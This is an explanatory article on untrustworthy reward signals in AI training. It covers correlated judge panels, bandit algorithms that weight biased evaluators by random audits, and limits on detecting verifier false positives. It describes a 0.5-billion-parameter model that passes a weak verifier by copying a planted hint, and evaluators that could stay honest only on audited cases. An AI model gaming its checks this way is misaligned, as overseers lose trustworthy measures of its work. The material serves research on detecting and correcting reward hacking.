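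Misreading the votes is the greater danger. When ten judges compare two systems on 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes, and a statistical test that treats these votes as independent will overstate the evidence for a difference between the systems. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, such a test found a significant difference where a test that counted each pair once did not.

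More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes don't recover much accuracy. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which scored 70.7 percent on the main task, below the 72.0 percent of a plain majority vote. On a different reasoning task, it scored 89.5 percent, slightly above the majority's 88.7. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy changed the main result by only 0.2 points, even though calculating those weights required the correct answers.

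An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated in a small group of judges and found that the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. Similarly, if judges fail together on only a few topics, the panel may be accurate on average but have a wrong majority on one of those topics.

### Honest about arithmetic, biased about politics

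*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies evaluators who are reliable on some topics but not others. For example, an evaluator might grade arithmetic honestly but reward political answers that match the user's opinions. If most questions were about arithmetic, a single trust score for this evaluator would be high, and the learner would rely on that score for politics too.

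Ghasemi and Crowley study a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each choice affects only the current reward. In every round the learner sees a context, such as the topic of a question, and picks an action. Each evaluator then reports the true reward plus noise and a bias that depends on both the context and the action. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the learner may never be able to identify the best action from these reports alone.

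The argument works by swapping the evaluators' roles. Suppose that on certain disputed topics the learner can choose action X or Y, and two groups of evaluators give opposite scores. Their reports fit two possible worlds:

| | Group A's scores (X, Y) | Group B's scores (X, Y) | True rewards (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: A is honest | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| World 2: B is honest | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |

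The learner sees the same scores in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it chooses X with probability q, its average loss per disputed round is 0.4(1 − q) in world 1 and 0.4q in world 2. These add up to 0.4, so in one of the worlds the loss is at least 0.2, half the gap between the two actions. If 1 percent of 100,000 rounds are disputed, the total regret in that world is at least 200, and it grows with more rounds.

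This is the same kind of argument as the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards, applied to people instead of sensors. It covers any way of combining the scores, including averages, medians, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm.

### A gap in the published proof

Ghasemi and Crowley's proof doesn't quite work. Their honest evaluators report the true rewards in each world, but their biased evaluators give the same scores in both. With the numbers above, those scores would be 0.3 for X and 0.7 for Y. These are the true rewards in world 2, so all the evaluators agree there, but they disagree in world 1. So a learner could tell the worlds apart by checking whether the evaluators are unanimous, whereas the theorem requires the reports to be identical in both worlds.

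If the biased evaluators always report the opposite of the truth, a learner that knows honest people are in the minority could find the truth by siding with the smaller group. For example, if two of the ten evaluators are honest in both worlds, X gets the higher score from two people in world 1 and from eight in world 2, so the learner can tell the worlds apart.

The swap in the table avoids this by keeping every score fixed and changing only who is honest. But if the groups have two and eight members, the honest group is a minority in one world and a majority in the other. The argument then holds only if the learner doesn't know whether the majority is honest.

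Adding a third group of evaluators removes that requirement. Suppose two of ten evaluators report 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y, two report the reverse, and the other six give both actions a score of 1. The first pair is honest in one world and the second pair in the other, so both worlds have exactly two honest evaluators and identical reports. The theorem therefore holds even for a learner that knows how many evaluators are honest, though it needs a different proof from the published one.

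This construction works for any honest share up to one half. Above that, too few evaluators remain to imitate the honest ones, and a learner that knows most evaluators are honest on every topic can follow the majority. The 2017 theory of corrupt rewards requires reports from more than 2q places for much the same reason. Majority voting can therefore still be useful, but a developer who relies on it needs some reason other than the votes themselves to believe that most evaluators are honest on each topic.

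The published bound is also weaker than it needs to be. The last step of its derivation divides by two one time too many, so it puts the loss per disputed round at a quarter of the gap instead of half.

### Checking the evaluators

An audit of one disputed round can separate the two worlds, since it shows whether the chosen action was good. In their earlier paper, from February 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley use such checks to judge the evaluators instead of training the learner on them directly. They call the checks *axioms*, meaning facts that are easy to verify, such as whether an action broke a safety rule. After each check, the algorithm multiplies every evaluator's weight by

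e^(−η × error),

where the error is the distance between the evaluator's report and the result of the check, and η controls how quickly trust changes.

Suppose eight evaluators are biased, two are honest, and all start with equal weight. If η is 0.5 and the biased evaluators' errors are 0.4 larger on average, each check multiplies their weight relative to the honest pair's by about e^−0.2. After 20 checks, the eight together have about 7 percent as much weight as the honest two. The size of the majority matters little because the algorithm adjusts each evaluator's weight by its errors, regardless of how many others agree with it.

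Noise in the checks can let an evaluator tell smaller lies without losing influence. If the noise has scale σ, the paper's guarantee that a biased evaluator loses influence applies only when the bias exceeds 2σ. With σ = 0.1, an evaluator might be able to add 0.2 to every score for a favourite action, enough to make an action worth 0.5 look better than one worth 0.6.

This algorithm gives each evaluator one weight for all topics. In the later paper, from March 2026, the CESA-LinUCB algorithm instead learns when to trust each evaluator, using a small model for each one that predicts their reliability from the context. A random fraction p of rounds is audited, and only those rounds update the trust models. In every round, the algorithm weights the reports by predicted trust, uses them to update its estimate of each action's reward, and favors actions that have high estimates or that it hasn't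 yet tried enough.

Over T rounds, Ghasemi and Crowley bound the total regret by three terms, leaving out constants and logarithms:

√(T × D ÷ p) + d√T + εT.

D measures the complexity of the boundary between topics on which an evaluator is reliable and those on which they aren't, d is the number of features that describe a context, and ε is the largest bias the algorithm tolerates in an evaluator it trusts. The first two terms grow more slowly than T, so their contribution per round shrinks towards zero. Auditing a quarter as often doubles the first term. The last term's contribution per round doesn't shrink, so tolerating a bias of 0.02 may add a loss of 0.02 in every round.

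Random audits can be slow to find a rare problem. If a developer audits 5 percent of rounds and 1 percent are disputed, only 0.05 percent of rounds, or one in 2,000, will be both audited and disputed. If it takes ten such audits to be reasonably confident about who is honest, the learner will need about 20,000 rounds.

Some audits have to be random. Auditing only the rounds where evaluators disagree would be quicker, since 2,000 rounds include 20 disputed ones and the same budget of 100 audits could cover them all. But it would miss every mistake that the evaluators share, such as the 9.1 percent of unanimous verdicts that were wrong in Kohli's experiment.

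### A test with two honest evaluators in ten

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the March algorithm on ten simulated evaluators. Two were honest, and five gave every action a score of about 1. The other three were honest in half of the contexts and reversed the reward in the rest. With audits, the algorithm's regret levelled off at about 100. The regret of an ordinary learner without audits kept growing, and a learner that used the median score did even worse.

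A simple version of the set-up shows why. Suppose a good action is worth 0.7 and a bad one 0.3, a liar reports one minus the true reward, and all three liars reverse their reports in the same contexts. Leaving out the noise, the combined scores are:

| Contexts | Average score (good, bad) | Median score (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|
| The three are honest | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.65 |
| The three lie | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.85 |

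When the three lie, the average slightly favours the bad action, and the median can't tell the two actions apart.

Ghasemi and Crowley describe this panel as 80 percent adversarial, which makes the test sound harder than it is. The five evaluators who approve of everything add the same amount to both actions, so they favour neither. Among the rest, the liars outnumber the honest evaluators three to two, and only in half of the contexts. Eight evaluators who consistently told the same lie would be a harder test.

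Results improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5 percent and changed little above that. Below about 1 percent, the algorithm couldn't learn which evaluators to trust. These thresholds probably depend on how common the disputed contexts are. In this simulation the liars were dishonest half the time, so a random audit was far more likely to catch them than in the example where 1 percent of rounds are disputed.

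The guarantee also assumes that each audit is more likely than not to show correctly whether an evaluator is reliable. Evaluators who approve of everything could violate this assumption. The audit records only whether the chosen action was good, and a learner that has improved mostly chooses good actions, so an evaluator who always approves will usually match the audit and appear reliable. The harm may be small, because praising every action equally doesn't change how the actions rank.

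### One verifier judging alone

An automatic verifier, such as a test suite, is like a panel with one member, so no other reports can contradict it. Moya and colleagues ask what a developer could learn about the verifier's mistakes from a complete record of training. The record includes every question, answer and verdict, the model's parameters, and everything calculated from them. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and call its false positives *accepted errors*.

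A rising reward can hide these errors. If the pass rate rises from 60 to 80 percent while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 20 to 50 percent, correct passing answers fall from 48 to 40 percent of all answers.

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what the record can reveal:

- **Detection.** The record looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. Any alarm based on it would therefore go off equally often in both cases.
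- **Location.** Even if a developer knows that accepted errors exist, no method based on the record can guarantee to label a given accepted answer correctly. For every method, there is a possible case in which the label is wrong at least half the time.
- **Selective control.** No adjustment to training based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

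This follows from another swap. Suppose the verifier accepts answers X and Y, and only one is correct. The record is the same whichever one is correct. Making X rarer reduces errors if Y is correct, but reduces correct answers if X is.

In these results, any accepted answer may be right or wrong. The proofs leave out knowledge of the task, which a programmer uses when reading an answer and seeing that it just lists the expected outputs. The limits therefore apply to methods that look only for patterns in the verifier's feedback, not to reviewers who understand the work or to extra checks such as renaming the trains in a logic puzzle.

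### Using audits to correct training

In this setting, the developer uses an audit to learn whether an accepted answer is correct. Lowering the probability of the errors found in audits can also make correct answers rarer, because the model's parameters affect many answers at once.

Moya and colleagues therefore use a *projected audit correction*, which keeps only the part of the push at right angles to g, the direction in parameter space in which the verifier's reward rises fastest. At that moment, the correction neither speeds up nor slows down the rise in accepted answers. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction reduces accepted errors, it increases accepted correct answers by the same amount.

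An invented example with two parameters shows the effect. Let g be (1, 0), and let the probability of accepted errors rise fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The rates of change are then:

| Training | Accepted answers | Accepted errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| With the full push against errors | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| With the projected correction | +1.00 | −0.04 | +1.04 |

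The projected correction must outweigh the verifier's pressure towards errors. If the correction were half as strong, accepted errors in this example would still increase, at a rate of 0.28. The proof also assumes that the audits cover every kind of error the model makes, although partial coverage can work if the audited errors point the correction in the right direction.

The researchers tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question came with a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After the model trained on the verifier's reward alone, 99.4 percent of its answers passed, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2 percent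 were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2 percent.

This is a large improvement, but the task suited auditing. The researchers had planted one easy trick, and the model already used it often before reinforcement learning began, so even a few audits would have found many examples. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers would also be expensive if each check took a programmer an hour. A coding agent with many rare tricks would be harder to correct, because finding one trick may reveal nothing about the others.

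### Who audits the auditor?

An auditor is one more source of reports and can be mistaken, deceived or bribed. If a developer needs audits because evaluators may be wrong, the auditors seem to need audits for the same reason, and so on without end. Neither the March paper nor the September paper solves this problem. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude adversaries who corrupt the audits, and Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate audit labels can weaken their correction.

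The auditor doesn't have to be perfect, though, because random mistakes slow learning without preventing it. Suppose each useful audit independently identifies the honest group 75 percent of the time. The majority of nine audits will then be right about 95 percent of the time. If each audit is right only 60 percent of the time, it takes about 65 audits to reach the same confidence. At one useful audit per 2,000 rounds, that means waiting 130,000 rounds instead of 18,000.

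Mistakes that auditors share with the evaluators are much worse. If the auditors flatter users on the same political questions as the biased group, their audits will always confirm that group's reports. The role-swap argument then applies to the enlarged panel, because the evaluators' reports and the audits are consistent with either of two worlds.

So the regress can stop at an auditor whose errors have different causes from the panel's, as long as the auditor is right about the disputed cases more often than not. Rank or general reliability isn't enough. A frontier model would be a poor auditor for a panel of other frontier models because such models often err together. A person who runs the program on new inputs, or opens the vault to look for the diamond, is much more likely to find what the panel missed. The developer still has to trust that check, but this assumes less than trusting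 most of the panel on every topic.

Developers who have a small set of cases with independently known answers can test part of this assumption by comparing the auditor's errors with the panel's on those cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a trusted set to measure the mistakes judges share and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. In eight tests on outside data, with 100 labelled examples each, their procedure always chose a plain majority vote. A trusted set provides little evidence about topics it leaves out.

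In the method of Moya and colleagues, audit results change the model directly, so a model that finds an error the auditors miss will keep being rewarded for it. Developers could notice such an error if they reserved some audits for evaluation, preferably using a different method. Using audits to weight the evaluators instead gives the model less direct pressure to exploit the auditors' mistakes, but the audits need to be hard to predict, because an evaluator who learns which cases get audited can be honest on those and biased on the rest.

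None of this helps when nobody can check the disputed cases. If a hidden theft would fool every available inspector, the developer could audit every round and still not learn which reporters were telling the truth.
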